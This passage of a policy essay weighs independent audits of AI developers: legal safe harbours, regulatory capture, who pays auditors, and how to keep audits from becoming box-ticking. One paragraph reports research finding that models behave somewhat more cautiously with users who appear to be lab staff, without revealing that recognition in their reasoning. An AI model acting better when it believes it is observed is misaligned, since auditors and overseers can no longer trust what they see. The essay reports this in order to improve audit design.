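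Ball's supporters can answer that courts act slowly and only after harm has occurred, while a certifier can ask for safeguards in advance. They can add that a developer may not be deterred by damages larger than its worth. These are good arguments for certification, but not for the legal protection, which mainly serves to persuade companies to volunteer. If the law requires an audit, it doesn't need to offer anything in return. Anthropic (2026) takes this position in its proposed framework for federal law, under which compliance wouldn't by itself confer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law.

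Audits could also protect large developers from competition. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after lobbying against the bill the year before. One expert told Fortune that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. The revenue threshold removes much of this risk, because a start-up that earns less than $500 million doesn't have to comply. But an audit would cost a company just above the threshold a much larger share of its revenue than it would cost OpenAI.

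The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license independent verification organisations to judge whether companies' frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Supporters hope that steady demand will produce better auditors, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market and draw engineers into the field. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, the market could fail as it did in Gujarat, where auditors hired by industrial plants underreported pollution. Tech Policy Press cites Enron as a similar warning and recommends paying auditors from a common fund.

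Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A developer can easily prepare for an auditor who runs the same tests every year, and a model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko reports that when Transluce changed the user's apparent identity but kept the task the same, the model was somewhat more cautious with users who appeared to be AI lab employees. The effect was small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised someone. An embedded auditor who logs in with a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

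Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples of real use and tests that look for new problems in advance, along with the freedom to choose some of their tests after the audit has begun. Illinois doesn't require its first audits until 2028, so there is time to write that freedom into the rules.
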